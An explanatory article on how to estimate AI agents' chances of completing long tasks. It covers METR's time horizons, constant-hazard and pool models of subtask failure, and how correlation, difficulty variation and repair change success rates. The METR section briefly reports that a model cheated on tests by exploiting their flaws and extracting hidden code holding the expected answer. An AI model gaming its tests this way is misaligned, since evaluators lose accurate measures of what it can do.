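# Treating subtasks as independent when estimating AI task success

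## What it means to treat subtasks as independent

Treating subtasks as independent is a simplification that forecasters and evaluators make when they estimate how likely an AI agent is to complete a long task. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it repeatedly run commands, read the results and choose its next action until it submits an answer or runs out of budget. Forecasters and evaluators divide the task into subtasks, all of which must go right for the whole to succeed. They then give each subtask its own chance of failure and multiply the chances of success. In a data-conversion job, the subtasks might be reading the files, inferring the conversion rule, writing the script and checking its output. How finely to divide a task is a modelling choice, so another analyst could divide the same job into forty subtasks.

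Since people would count subtasks differently, estimates commonly use the time a skilled person needs for the task instead, on the assumption that a longer task has more places to fail. Much of the data relating agents' success to human time comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### METR's test suite and the 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 97 come from an existing collection named HCAST and take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven are machine-learning research problems of eight hours each from another collection, RE-Bench. The team added 66 single-step tasks that take a person seconds. In one of the shortest tasks, which takes a person three seconds, the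 agent identifies which of four files is a shell script. In a 56-minute task, the agent writes a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the agent makes a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors.

Professionals with about five years of experience on average attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became each task's length. For 21 tasks the researchers used their own estimates. Each agent then made about eight runs at every task, and the team reduced each run to a success or a failure. To these results they fitted an S-shaped curve, one for each agent:

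P(success) = σ(β · (log H − log t))

Here t is the human time of the task, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. METR calls this the agent's 50% time horizon and reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. The formula does not include subtasks, and it describes how success falls with task length but does not explain why.

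On the original suite, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling about every 207 days. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. That suite then began to run short of long tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a warning to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June METR (2026) found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how to treat runs in which the model cheated by exploiting flaws in the test, for instance by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer.

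The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations of public models on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Because Faisal's account is two steps removed from METR, it is safest to treat the figure as an order of magnitude, tens of hours. First-hand estimates are also imprecise. Nine months after the original paper, Kwa put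 the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the models of that time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can manage by how much human labour they would take. A horizon of a work week therefore does not mean that the agent works for a week, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do.

### Ord's constant-hazard model

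What sort of process would make success fall with length in this way? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, took an answer from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next step given no failure so far. In the simplest case the hazard rate never changes. If h is the chance of failing at each subtask, the chance of getting through n of them is

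S(n) = (1 − h)^n

and success falls to one half after

n½ = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − h)

subtasks. Radioactive atoms decay in the same pattern, and n½ is the agent's half-life. Ord states the model in minutes of human time, so that METR's 50% time horizon becomes the half-life directly. The version in subtasks is the same model taken in steps.

An agent that gets 98% of subtasks right has h = 0.02. If subtasks are independent, its chance of completing a 50-subtask task is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so it fails nearly two in three such tasks despite its low error rate on each subtask. Its half-life is −0.6931 / −0.0202, or about 34 subtasks.

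| Subtasks in the task | Success at 98% per subtask | Success at 99% per subtask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 82% | 90% |
| 34 | 50% | 71% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% |
| 100 | 13% | 37% |
| 200 | 2% | 13% |

Halving the failure rate from 2% to 1% roughly doubles the half-life, from 34 subtasks to 69. For small h, the half-life is close to 0.69/h. So in this model, if the time horizon doubles every few months, the hazard rate halves over the same period.

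Ord starts with a task made up of many equal subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure, all of which the agent must pass. The chance of success then falls exponentially with the number of subtasks. He points out that the model requires only that the chance of success depend on the total time the task would take a human, whether that hour is divided into one stretch of 60 minutes, six of ten minutes, or one of 20 minutes and forty of one minute. For example, fifty subtasks with a 98% chance of success each give the same overall chance, 36%, as 25 subtasks twice as long with a 96.04% chance each. This is a large part of the model's appeal, because under a constant hazard the estimate doesn't depend on how the analyst divides the task.

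Treating subtasks as independent implies that doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. It also fixes the ratios between time horizons at different success rates. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine divides the horizon by about ten. Ord calculates that if horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. METR does not measure the 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks, and very short ones, so any figure quoted for it depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

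Ord drew exponential curves over METR's data for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, with one free parameter instead of two. He called the result merely suggestive and asked for a proper statistical test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, while the exponential model predicts about a third. Ord considered this difference within the noise. However, Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons across the AI models they tested, consistently more than the predicted factor of three, and later fits also depart from a constant hazard.

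People departed from the pattern more visibly. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would leave them at about 6% on tasks of 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the human curve may pool testers of different ability. A mixture of exponential curves falls more slowly than a single one, even if each person has a constant hazard.

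### Subtasks drawn from a pool

A year later, in the forum post *A (Slightly) Mechanistic Theory for Exponentially Increasing AI Time Horizons?*, Sourbut (2026) gave the hazard rate a more concrete meaning. He argues that human time is a noisy estimate of the number of somewhat challenging requirements, or subtasks, in a task. He imagines each domain as a large pool of possible subtasks, with longer tasks drawing more of them. The hazard rate, h, is the share of the pool that the agent cannot do. If that share is 2%, a short task will occasionally include an impossible subtask, while a task with more than about 50 subtasks will usually include at least one. Sourbut also calculates that an agent with a half-life of one hour would complete a 24-hour task about once in sixteen million tries.

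The formula is still (1 − h)^n, but the randomness comes from a different source. In the string-of-steps picture, the agent runs a fresh risk at every step, so a second attempt at the same task might go better. In the pure form of the pool picture, chance only determines which subtasks the task contains. Those subtasks fix the outcome, so a rerun will fail if the first run failed. Sourbut does not hold to the pure form, and allows that some subtasks succeed on some attempts and not on others. Averaged over many tasks, the two pictures produce the same success curve, so a good fit to that curve is not evidence for one over the other. The difference matters when deciding whether to pay for another attempt.

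In the pool picture, subtasks are independent because they enter a task at random, so finding one that the agent cannot do reveals nothing about the rest. In actual tasks, subtasks are more closely related. The eight-hour job of speeding up a trading program with graphics-processor code will contain a dozen requirements that call on the same specialised knowledge, and an agent without that knowledge will fail several of them together. Sourbut acknowledges in a footnote that subtasks are not equally likely to follow from one another and that the model ignores this. He adds that within a domain such as software engineering, a model that combines subtasks "somewhat randomly" seems to do OK. He offers no data of his own for this claim, and its support is the rough fit that Ord had reported. A smooth aggregate curve is weak support, because tasks with clustered subtasks can also produce a smooth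 decline. The claim needs testing in software and in other domains.

### Four assumptions in one formula

The formula (1 − h)^n rests on four assumptions, and people often use "independence" to mean all four. A task can break any one of them while satisfying the rest.

Treating subtasks as independent means assuming that the task fails if any subtask fails, with no alternative route and no later repair. Ord took the fit of his curve as indirect evidence that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The transcripts that Kwa and colleagues read suggest that this was already changing. Repeated failed actions accounted for 12 of 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model, but only 2 of 32 by the later o1. Sourbut keeps the assumption by counting a subtask as failed only if the agent never completes it, even after retrying. It is harder to define subtasks in a way that accounts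 for alternative routes. For example, if either of two methods will work at some stage, and each fails 2% of the time independently, the stage fails on average once in 2,500 attempts.

Subtasks are statistically independent when success or failure on one carries no information about success or failure on another. This is easy to confuse with whether the work can be divided up, which METR uses to decide what counts as one task. METR explains that solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is not a thousand-hour task, because one could hand the problems to a thousand people. A long task in its sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. Work that divides neatly can still lack statistical independence. If many of the thousand problems depended on one theorem that the underlying model gets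 wrong, a thousand agents given the problems would fail on many of them. Conversely, each fix in the debugging job could build on the one before while the risk of botching it stayed the same throughout. Still, METR's definition selects long tasks whose later parts build on their earlier parts, where one would expect failures to be connected.

The formula also gives every subtask the same failure rate. Ord assumes only the same rate per minute of human time, which allows a longer subtask to be riskier than a shorter one. Even this weaker assumption is doubtful across tasks. Kwa and colleagues note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for the models, and that at a given length the models do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment. Ord notes in a footnote that if some tasks are easier per minute than others, the success curve for the whole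 suite averages several exponentials and falls more slowly than any single exponential would. The failure rate per minute could then be constant within every task but appear to decline in the aggregate.

Finally, longer tasks must draw more subtasks from the same pool as shorter ones. Sourbut lists ways this could fail. Long tasks may repeat similar activities or offer more alternative pathways, either of which would make them easier than the formula implies. They may also require planning and coordination that short tasks don't, which would make them harder. In METR's original suite, the shortest tasks came from a different collection than the rest, and the agents' success rates jump at the boundary between the two. Human time is also an uncertain measure of how many subtasks a task contains. When METR's team compared two groups of people on issues in its own code, outside contractors took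 5 to 18 times longer than the engineers who maintained it, and the agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. The implied number of subtasks for the same issue therefore differed by up to a factor of 18, depending on which group was timed.

### The chain rule

None of this makes multiplication itself a mistake. Write A₁ for the event that the agent succeeds at the first subtask, A₂ for the second, and so on. Then

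P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any events at all, however entangled. The product is the chance that every subtask succeeds, so it is also the chance that the task succeeds whenever the whole needs every subtask. Each factor is a conditional probability: the chance of passing this subtask, given that the agent passed all the earlier ones. One minus that factor is the hazard rate at that point. Call it h₁ for the first subtask, h₂ for the second and so on, and

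S(n) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

is exact. Errors enter when an estimator replaces these factors with something easier to obtain.

One common replacement for the conditional probability is the marginal probability, the chance of passing a subtask regardless of what happened earlier. Suppose an agent attempts a two-part task 100 times and passes each part 90 times. Multiplying the marginals gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. But if 87 of the 90 runs that passed the first part also passed the second, the conditional probability is 87/90, or 96.7%, and the correct product is 0.9 × 0.967 = 87%. The marginal rate for the second part is too low because it includes the 10 runs that failed the first part, only 3 of which passed the second. Those runs have no bearing on the chance of completing the whole task. If the two parts were independent, the conditional and marginal probabilities would be equal,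 and multiplying the marginals would give the correct answer.

Another simplification is to use a single constant rate in place of h₁, h₂ and the rest. This often makes little difference within one task of known length. If 25 of the 50 subtasks in the earlier example failed 1% of the time and the other 25 failed 3% of the time, whole-task success would be 36.3%, against 36.4% with 2% throughout. The error can be large when someone measures the rate at one length and applies it at another. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of misreading the instructions at the first subtask and a 1% chance of failing at each subtask after that. It completes ten-subtask tasks 82% of the time, which corresponds to a constant rate of 1.94% per subtask. Extended to 100 subtasks, that constant rate predicts 14% success. The true figure is 0.9 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 33%, so the estimate is too low by more than half even though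 the subtasks are independent.

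## Calculating how correlation changes the success rate

How often an agent completes the whole task depends on the success rates of the individual subtasks and on whether failures at different subtasks occur in the same runs or in different ones. The overlap between failures can change the result a great deal.

### The limits that fixed success rates allow

Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent passes each of them in 90 of 100 runs. Each step then fails ten times, for 100 failures in total. If the failures all fall in the same ten runs, the other 90 runs succeed. If every run contains exactly one failure, no run succeeds. If the steps fail independently, the failures are spread over the runs at random, and about 35 runs succeed.

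The general limits are the Fréchet bounds, after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. Write pᵢ for the marginal chance of passing subtask i and fᵢ = 1 − pᵢ for the chance of failing it. Then

max(0, 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)) ≤ P(whole task succeeds) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

The upper limit holds because an agent cannot complete the task more often than it passes the hardest subtask. The lower limit holds because subtask failures cause the most runs to fail when no two occur in the same run. Each limit is reached under some pattern of dependence between subtasks, so the marginal probabilities alone cannot give tighter limits.

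| Subtasks | Success on each | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 95% | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 98% | 0% | 36% | 98% |

When the subtasks' failure rates add up to much less than one, the success rate calculated by assuming independence is close to the lowest possible rate, so dependence can raise the success rate noticeably but can hardly lower it. For longer or less reliable tasks, dependence can move the rate in either direction, which is why *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats the independent product as only a baseline that the true rate may lie well above or below. The same holds in reliability theory for a series system, a machine that works only if all its components work. According to *Use of copula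 functions in error assessment* (2025), such a system can be more or less reliable with dependent components than with independent ones, depending on the kind of dependence.

The success rate can fall below the independent figure only if passing earlier subtasks makes failure on a later one more likely. This can happen when every subtask in a task is of a different kind. Suppose there are 100 kinds of subtask, the agent cannot do two of them, and a task consists of 50 different kinds chosen at random. The chance that the task includes neither of the two is 25%, compared with 36% if each subtask were drawn independently. Each subtask the agent passes removes one of the 98 kinds it can do from the pool, so the chance that it cannot do the next one rises from 2% for the first subtask to 3.9% for the fiftieth. The effect becomes negligible in a pool of many thousands of kinds.

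For two subtasks, a single extra number is enough to calculate the answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula as

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the two outcomes. In their example, one fair coin decides both steps. If heads means that both succeed, each step succeeds half the time and so does the task. If heads means success at the first step and failure at the second, each step still succeeds half the time but the task never does. The product of the marginals is 25% in both cases. For the agent in the previous section that passed each of two parts in 90 of 100 runs and both parts in 87, the formula gives a correlation of 0.67.

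With three or more subtasks, even a full list of pairwise correlations does not determine the task's success rate. Suppose the first two subtasks each depend on a separate fair coin, succeeding on heads, and the third succeeds only when the coins match. Every pair of subtasks is then independent, yet all three succeed 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected if all three were independent. If the third subtask instead succeeds only when the coins differ, every pair is still independent, but the task never succeeds.

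Lin and colleagues get round this by correlating each step with the record so far, that is, with whether every earlier step succeeded. Let R be the chance of a clean record up to a given step, p the step's marginal success rate and ρ its correlation with the clean record. The conditional success rate that belongs in the chain rule then exceeds the marginal one by

ρ · √(p(1 − p)) · √((1 − R) / R)

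The last factor grows as clean records become rarer. For a step with a 98% marginal success rate and a correlation of 0.1, the failure rate among clean runs is about 1.5% instead of 2% when 90% of runs are still clean, and 0.6% when only half are. A correlation that has little effect early in a task can therefore have a large effect later. If these correlations are all zero or positive, the product of the marginals either equals the true success rate or underestimates it.

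Lin and colleagues found the predicted pattern in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores by text command. They ran Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, through 512 attempts at 134 games, with at most 50 steps per attempt. They counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from the goal, as measured by a built-in planner. Over 20 steps, multiplying the steps' marginal success rates gave 49%, while the observed rate of error-free records was 62%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. These rates measure error-free steps, not finished chores, and an agent can still finish a chore after a wrong step. The evidence is also limited because it comes from a preprint that used one simulated benchmark and small models. For a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation under this lenient definition of a correct step was too close to zero to determine its sign,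 although under stricter definitions it was clearly positive for both models.

Positive correlation therefore can't explain why a product of step rates is too high, so the rates themselves are suspect. Lin and colleagues also gave a single model chains of four unrelated questions and multiplied its stated confidence in each answer. In the one condition with measurably correlated errors, overconfidence about single answers shifted the product by about 0.47, and dependence by about 0.05.

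### Subtasks of the same kind in blocks

In Sourbut's model, subtasks are drawn from a pool, and an agent that cannot do 2% of the pool has a 36% chance of completing 50 subtasks only if the draws are independent. When consecutive subtasks require the same knowledge, such as five parts of a programming job that use one library, the agent passes or fails them together.

If the 50 subtasks come in blocks of five of one kind, the agent has only ten separate chances to meet a kind it can't do, so the success rate is 0.98^10, or 82%. The rate is 60% with blocks of two, 90% with blocks of ten, and 98%, the upper Fréchet limit, if all 50 subtasks are of one kind. The agent fails 2% of subtasks in every case.

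The shape of the curve hardly changes. With blocks of five, success on n subtasks is 0.98^(n/5), which is the same as a constant failure rate of 0.4% per subtask. It is still an exponential, with a half-life of about 172 subtasks instead of 34. The blocks need not be equal, either. Suppose each subtask has a chance s of being the same kind as the one before and otherwise comes fresh from the pool. An agent that has passed everything so far can only fail at a fresh kind, so

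S(n) = (1 − h) × (1 − (1 − s) × h)^(n − 1)

With h = 0.02 and s = 0.8, which makes the average block five subtasks long, the result for 50 subtasks is 81%.

The effect of correlation on an estimate depends on how the failure rate was measured. An analyst who fits a constant hazard to whole-task results will get 0.4% even without knowing about the blocks, because the fitted rate already includes the effect of short-range correlation. METR's time horizons also come from whole tasks, so they include any clustering in those tasks. An analyst who tests subtasks one at a time will find a failure rate of 2%, multiply the subtask success rates, and predict 36% for a task that the agent completes 82% of the time.

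Some projections do start from single steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) estimates the success rate per step from a random sample of steps in the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, to predict the success and cost of a million-step run before paying for it. The puzzle suits this method unusually well for two reasons that don't apply to ordinary work. The correct answer to every step is known in advance, so each sampled step can start from the position that a faultless run would have reached, and the measured error rate stayed stable as the puzzle grew.

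A failure rate fitted to whole tasks accounts for the correlation only if the tasks are much longer than the blocks. With blocks of five subtasks, an agent completes 98% of one-subtask tasks and also 98% of five-subtask tasks. Someone with data only on one-subtask tasks would infer a failure rate of 2% per subtask and make the same mistake as the analyst who tests subtasks one at a time.

The success rate rises only when the next subtask resembles the last one more often than it would with independent draws. Independent draws from a pool of modest size will sometimes bring up the same kind of subtask twice, and the agent will pass or fail both together. The chance of succeeding on all 50 draws is still exactly 0.98^50, because each draw has a 2% chance of being a subtask the agent can't do, whatever the previous draws were.

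### Difficulty shared by a whole task

Correlation that extends over a whole task behaves differently. Suppose an agent passes 99% of steps in half of its tasks and 91% in the other half, and that within each task the steps are independent. Its average success rate per step is 95%. At that average, a constant hazard gives a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps. The true figure is

½ × 0.99^100 + ½ × 0.91^100 = ½ × 36.6% + ½ × 0.008% = 18%

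which is about thirty times as high. Nearly all of the successes come from the easier half of the tasks, and averaging the two rates before raising them to a power loses sight of those tasks.

The mathematical reason is Jensen's inequality. For a function that curves upward, the average of the function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. Raising a success rate to the nth power is such a function for any n above one, and it curves more sharply as n grows. The two calculations agree at one step. At ten steps, the mixed tasks give 65% and the average rate gives 60%, a difference an evaluator could easily miss in a small sample. At 200 steps, they give 6.7% and 0.004%.

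Fitting a rate to whole tasks does not remove this error as it did with the blocks. A success rate of 18% at 100 steps corresponds to a constant failure rate of 1.7% per step. That rate predicts 84% success at ten steps, but the agent succeeds only 65% of the time. A rate fitted at ten steps would underestimate success at 100. No single rate is right at both lengths, because easy tasks make up a growing share of the runs that survive. The failure rate among surviving runs starts at 5%, falls to 3.4% after ten steps and reaches 1.1% after 50, even though it is constant within each task. This is the thick tail that Ord warned of in a footnote.

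Tasks of only two difficulties are a convenient fiction. A more natural assumption is that success rates per step vary smoothly from task to task, and statisticians often describe such variation with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b, and an average of a/(a + b). If the success rates per step follow this distribution, the chance of completing n steps, averaged over tasks, is

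S(n) = [a(a + 1) … (a + n − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1) … (a + b + n − 1)]

For large n, S(n) shrinks in proportion to n^(−b), a power law, which falls far more slowly than an exponential. When b = 1, the fraction simplifies to S(n) = a/(a + n).

Setting a = 49 and b = 1 keeps the average success rate at 98% per step. Half of the tasks have a failure rate below 1.4% per step, and one in twenty has a rate above 5.9%. The next table compares this case with independent subtasks and with blocks of five, all with the same 98% average.

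| Subtasks | Independent | Blocks of five | Difficulty varies between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 96% | 83% |
| 50 | 36% | 82% | 49% |
| 100 | 13% | 67% | 33% |
| 200 | 2% | 45% | 20% |
| 500 | 0.004% | 13% | 9% |
| 1,000 | below 0.001% | 2% | 5% |

Blocks give the higher success rate at first, but their curve is exponential and eventually drops below the power law. Under the power law, doubling the length of an already long task about halves the chance of success instead of squaring it. The failure rate among surviving runs is 1/(50 + n) after n steps, so it falls from 2% at the start to 1% after 50 steps.

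In this example, a correlation of only about 0.02 between any two steps of the same task produces these large differences. An evaluator would struggle to tell that correlation from zero by comparing pairs of steps. Its effect is large because it applies to every pair of steps, and a 200-step task has 19,900 pairs. Evaluators can look for shared difficulty in real data by running the same tasks repeatedly.

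With a = 49 and b = 1, the curve also has the same form as the S-shaped curve that METR fits, with a slope β of 1 (using natural logarithms) and a 50% horizon of 49 subtasks. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is at the upper end of the ratios that Kwa and colleagues measured. Variation in difficulty may therefore be one reason why the measured 80% horizons are shorter than a constant hazard predicts, though other explanations would produce the same ratio.

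A power-law tail should not be taken too literally, because it requires some tasks with failure rates arbitrarily close to zero. If even the easiest tasks have a failure rate of, say, 0.5% per step, the curve becomes an exponential with that rate once the agent has failed the harder tasks. The far end of the curve therefore depends on the easiest few percent of tasks, and ordinary evaluations provide little information about how easy those are.

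Uncertainty about the rate has the same effect as variation in it. A forecaster who thinks an agent's success rate per step is equally likely to be 99% or 91% should give it an 18% chance of completing 100 steps. Using the average, 95%, would make the forecast far too pessimistic.

### Common-cause failure

Reliability engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single event that disables several components, such as a flood that stops both the main pump and its backup. Similarly, an expired password, a server outage or a misread brief can make an agent fail several subtasks.

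In a task that needs every subtask, a shared cause does less damage than the individual failure rates suggest. Suppose each of 50 subtasks fails in 2% of runs, and that half of these failures come from an event that strikes 1% of runs and spoils every subtask in them. The rest are independent. The chance of completing the task is then

0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99)^50 = 60%

instead of 36%. Multiplying the marginal rates charges the agent fifty times for an event that can ruin a run only once.

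The calculation is the same as for a mixture in which 1% of runs have no chance of success. Unlike a task's difficulty, however, the cause may be gone by the next attempt. Its effect on the success curve depends on when it can occur. A fault present from the start, such as a missing file, causes the same share of short and long tasks to fail. An outage that can occur at any moment causes a larger share of long tasks to fail, and if it ends the run, it adds to the hazard rate and leaves the curve exponential.

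Shared causes of this kind can be a large part of the failures in a dataset. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of Who&When, a public collection of failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 26 of the 58 runs (45%) that used a hand-built team, the model provider's content filter had crashed the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled these runs mostly blamed a different agent. The count comes from a plain text search, so it does not depend on anyone's judgement of the transcripts. However, it covers only failed runs, some of which had probably gone wrong before the crash, so it cannot be used to estimate how often the filter would ruin a run that was going well.

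A shared cause can also distort the comparison between short and long tasks. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks of four lengths, in 23,392 attempts. In a trial run, three models on free accounts finished the short tasks but used up their daily quota before reaching the long ones. Their apparent success rates were up to 15% too high because the average left out the long tasks. If the researchers had counted the blocked attempts as failures, the models would have looked worse at long tasks than they were. The researchers replaced the affected models before the main study.

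Correlation has the opposite effect on backups. The two alternative methods in the previous section fail together once in 2,500 attempts if their failures are independent, but about once in 99 if half of each method's failures come from a cause that strikes both. *Use of stochastic orders and statistical dependence in error analysis* (2025) states that if dependence between two components makes the independence assumption underestimate the chance of success when both must work, it makes the assumption overestimate that chance when either is enough, and vice versa. An agent's task usually contains both arrangements, with a chain of necessary stages and, within some stages, more than one way to succeed. Assuming independence will then understate the chance of getting through the chain and overstate the value of the alternatives, so the overall estimate can be too low or too high.

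### The claim that correlated errors make success fall faster

Khanal and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about chains. They argue that errors are positively correlated across steps, since "a confused agent tends to stay confused", so success on long tasks is much lower than independence predicts. They give a derivation in an appendix.

It starts from T steps that each fail with probability ε, and assumes that the failures of any two steps have a covariance of ρε². The variance of the number of failed steps is then

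Tε(1 − ε) + T(T − 1)ρε²

which is correct. The second term grows with the square of T. From this the appendix concludes that

P(all steps succeed) ≤ exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

so that success falls faster than any exponential.

The conclusion does not follow. With the average number of failures held fixed, a larger variance means more runs with many failures and, usually, more runs with none. A task with two steps is enough to refute the bound. If each step fails 10% of the time and their failures have a covariance of 0.01 (ρ = 1 in the appendix's notation), both fail in 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.01 = 2% of runs. At least one fails in 10% + 10% − 2% = 18%, so both succeed in 82%. This is higher than both the 81% given by independence and the bound of exp(−0.21), or 81.1%.

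The appendix's correction for correlation has the wrong sign. For two steps, the exact probability that both succeed is (1 − ε)² plus the covariance. For more steps, when failures are rare and weakly correlated, the leading correction to the exponent is about as large as the one in the appendix, but positive.

With three or more steps, positive correlation between every pair does not guarantee a higher success rate than independence would give. The three coin-driven steps described earlier never all succeed. If a single coin instead decides all three in one run in ten, every pair of steps becomes positively correlated, but all three succeed in only 5% of runs, compared with 12.5% under independence. Such cases need a special three-way pattern, which the appendix does not assume. When success on each step is positively correlated with success on all the earlier steps, as it is when tasks differ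 in difficulty, the overall success rate is higher than the product of the steps' individual success rates.

Elsewhere Khanal and colleagues write that, with correlated errors, the chance of failure grows at least in proportion to ε·e^(ρT), "exponentially worse than the independent case". The lower Fréchet limit rules this out. Whatever the correlations, the chance of failing somewhere in T steps is at most εT, so at a fixed failure rate per step it can grow at most linearly with T. Unlimited exponential growth would also push the probability above 100%.

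The data could still show a faster decline for some other reason. The paper compares a model's success rate on long tasks with its success rate on short tasks raised to a power. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks and 22.2% of the long ones. If the long tasks are four times as long, independence predicts 0.758^4, or 33%. But the short tasks take a person up to five minutes and the long ones take 30 to 120 minutes, so the ratio in human time is at least six. At a ratio of six, the prediction is 19%, which is below the observed rate, and at a more typical ratio it is close to zero.

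A ratio of four is easier to defend if one counts the agent's own steps. In the paper's examples, short software tasks need four to six steps and long ones need 15 to 25, though some long document-processing tasks need only four to eight. Even with this ratio, Qwen3 30B is not typical of the ten models. Eight of them did better on the long tasks than the fourth power of their short-task success rate. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, completed 63% where the calculation gives 30%. Only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air did worse, the latter by two percentage points. If medium tasks are twice as long as short ones, six of the ten models did worse on them than predicted, one only very slightly. The average success rate then levelled off, at 76%, 60%, 51% and 52% from the shortest tasks to the longest. Differences in difficulty would produce this levelling off, but it could also mean that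 human time is a poor guide to how much the longest tasks demand of an agent.

Khanal and colleagues also point to early failures as a sign of correlated errors. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its short runs and 25% of its very long runs without completing a single subtask. A simpler explanation is that the first subtask of a very long task is more work, because the researchers divided every task into three to six subtasks regardless of its length. Long tasks may also be harder from the start.

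*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) contains a milder version of the same idea. It suggests that the chance of a fully correct output can be lower than pⁿ when errors cluster, because one wrong assumption produces a cascade, but adds that the correlations were not estimated. A cascade spoils later elements only in outputs that already contain an error, so it doesn't change the chance of a fully correct output. Suppose each of ten elements has a 2% chance of a fresh mistake, and every element after the first mistake is also wrong. The output is fully correct 0.98^10, or 82%, of the time, with or without the cascade. The cascade does lower the marginal success rates of the later elements, and multiplying all ten marginal rates gives 33%, so here too the product of the marginals is too low.

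The success rate falls faster than an exponential only if the hazard rate rises during the task. Suppose an agent that has passed every earlier subtask has a 1% chance of failing each of the first 50 and a 3% chance of failing each of the next 50. It completes the first half 61% of the time and the whole task 13% of the time, whereas a constant 1% failure rate would predict 37% for the whole task. The hazard might rise because small errors that don't end the run make later errors more likely, because the agent is running out of budget, or because the last subtasks are the hardest. If the last subtasks are simply harder, all the subtasks can still be fully independent, so an unusually fast fall in the success rate is no evidence of correlation.

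## Checking whether errors carry over from one step to the next

An agent reads its own earlier commands and answers before it chooses the next action, and it works on files it has already changed. Early events in a run can therefore affect the chance of failing later. The size of the effect on the success rate depends on whether a run can still succeed after an error.

If one failed subtask makes the whole task fail, the effect of that error on later steps doesn't change whether the task succeeds. The cascade in the previous section, for example, spoiled only outputs that already contained a mistake.

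Some changes during a run do matter in these strict tasks, because they also occur in runs without errors. The agent's context, the text the underlying model reads before each action, gets longer with every step, and models tend to become less accurate as it grows. An early choice can also be correct and still make later work harder. For example, a database layout that suits a program's first feature may obstruct the fifth.

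Whether an error carries over to later steps matters only if the agent can repair the error or the task tolerates it, which is true of many realistic tasks. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examines agents that search for evidence and write up an answer, and reports that 36.9% of successful runs contained errors.

### How much repair is worth

Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 2% of steps, repairs 90% of these errors, and fails the task if it leaves one unrepaired. The failure rate is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.2% per step. The half-life is ln 0.5 / ln 0.998 ≈ 346 steps, compared with about 34 without repairs, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 90%. Small changes in the repair rate have large effects. Repairing 95% of errors doubles the half-life to about 693 steps, while repairing only 80% halves it to about 173.

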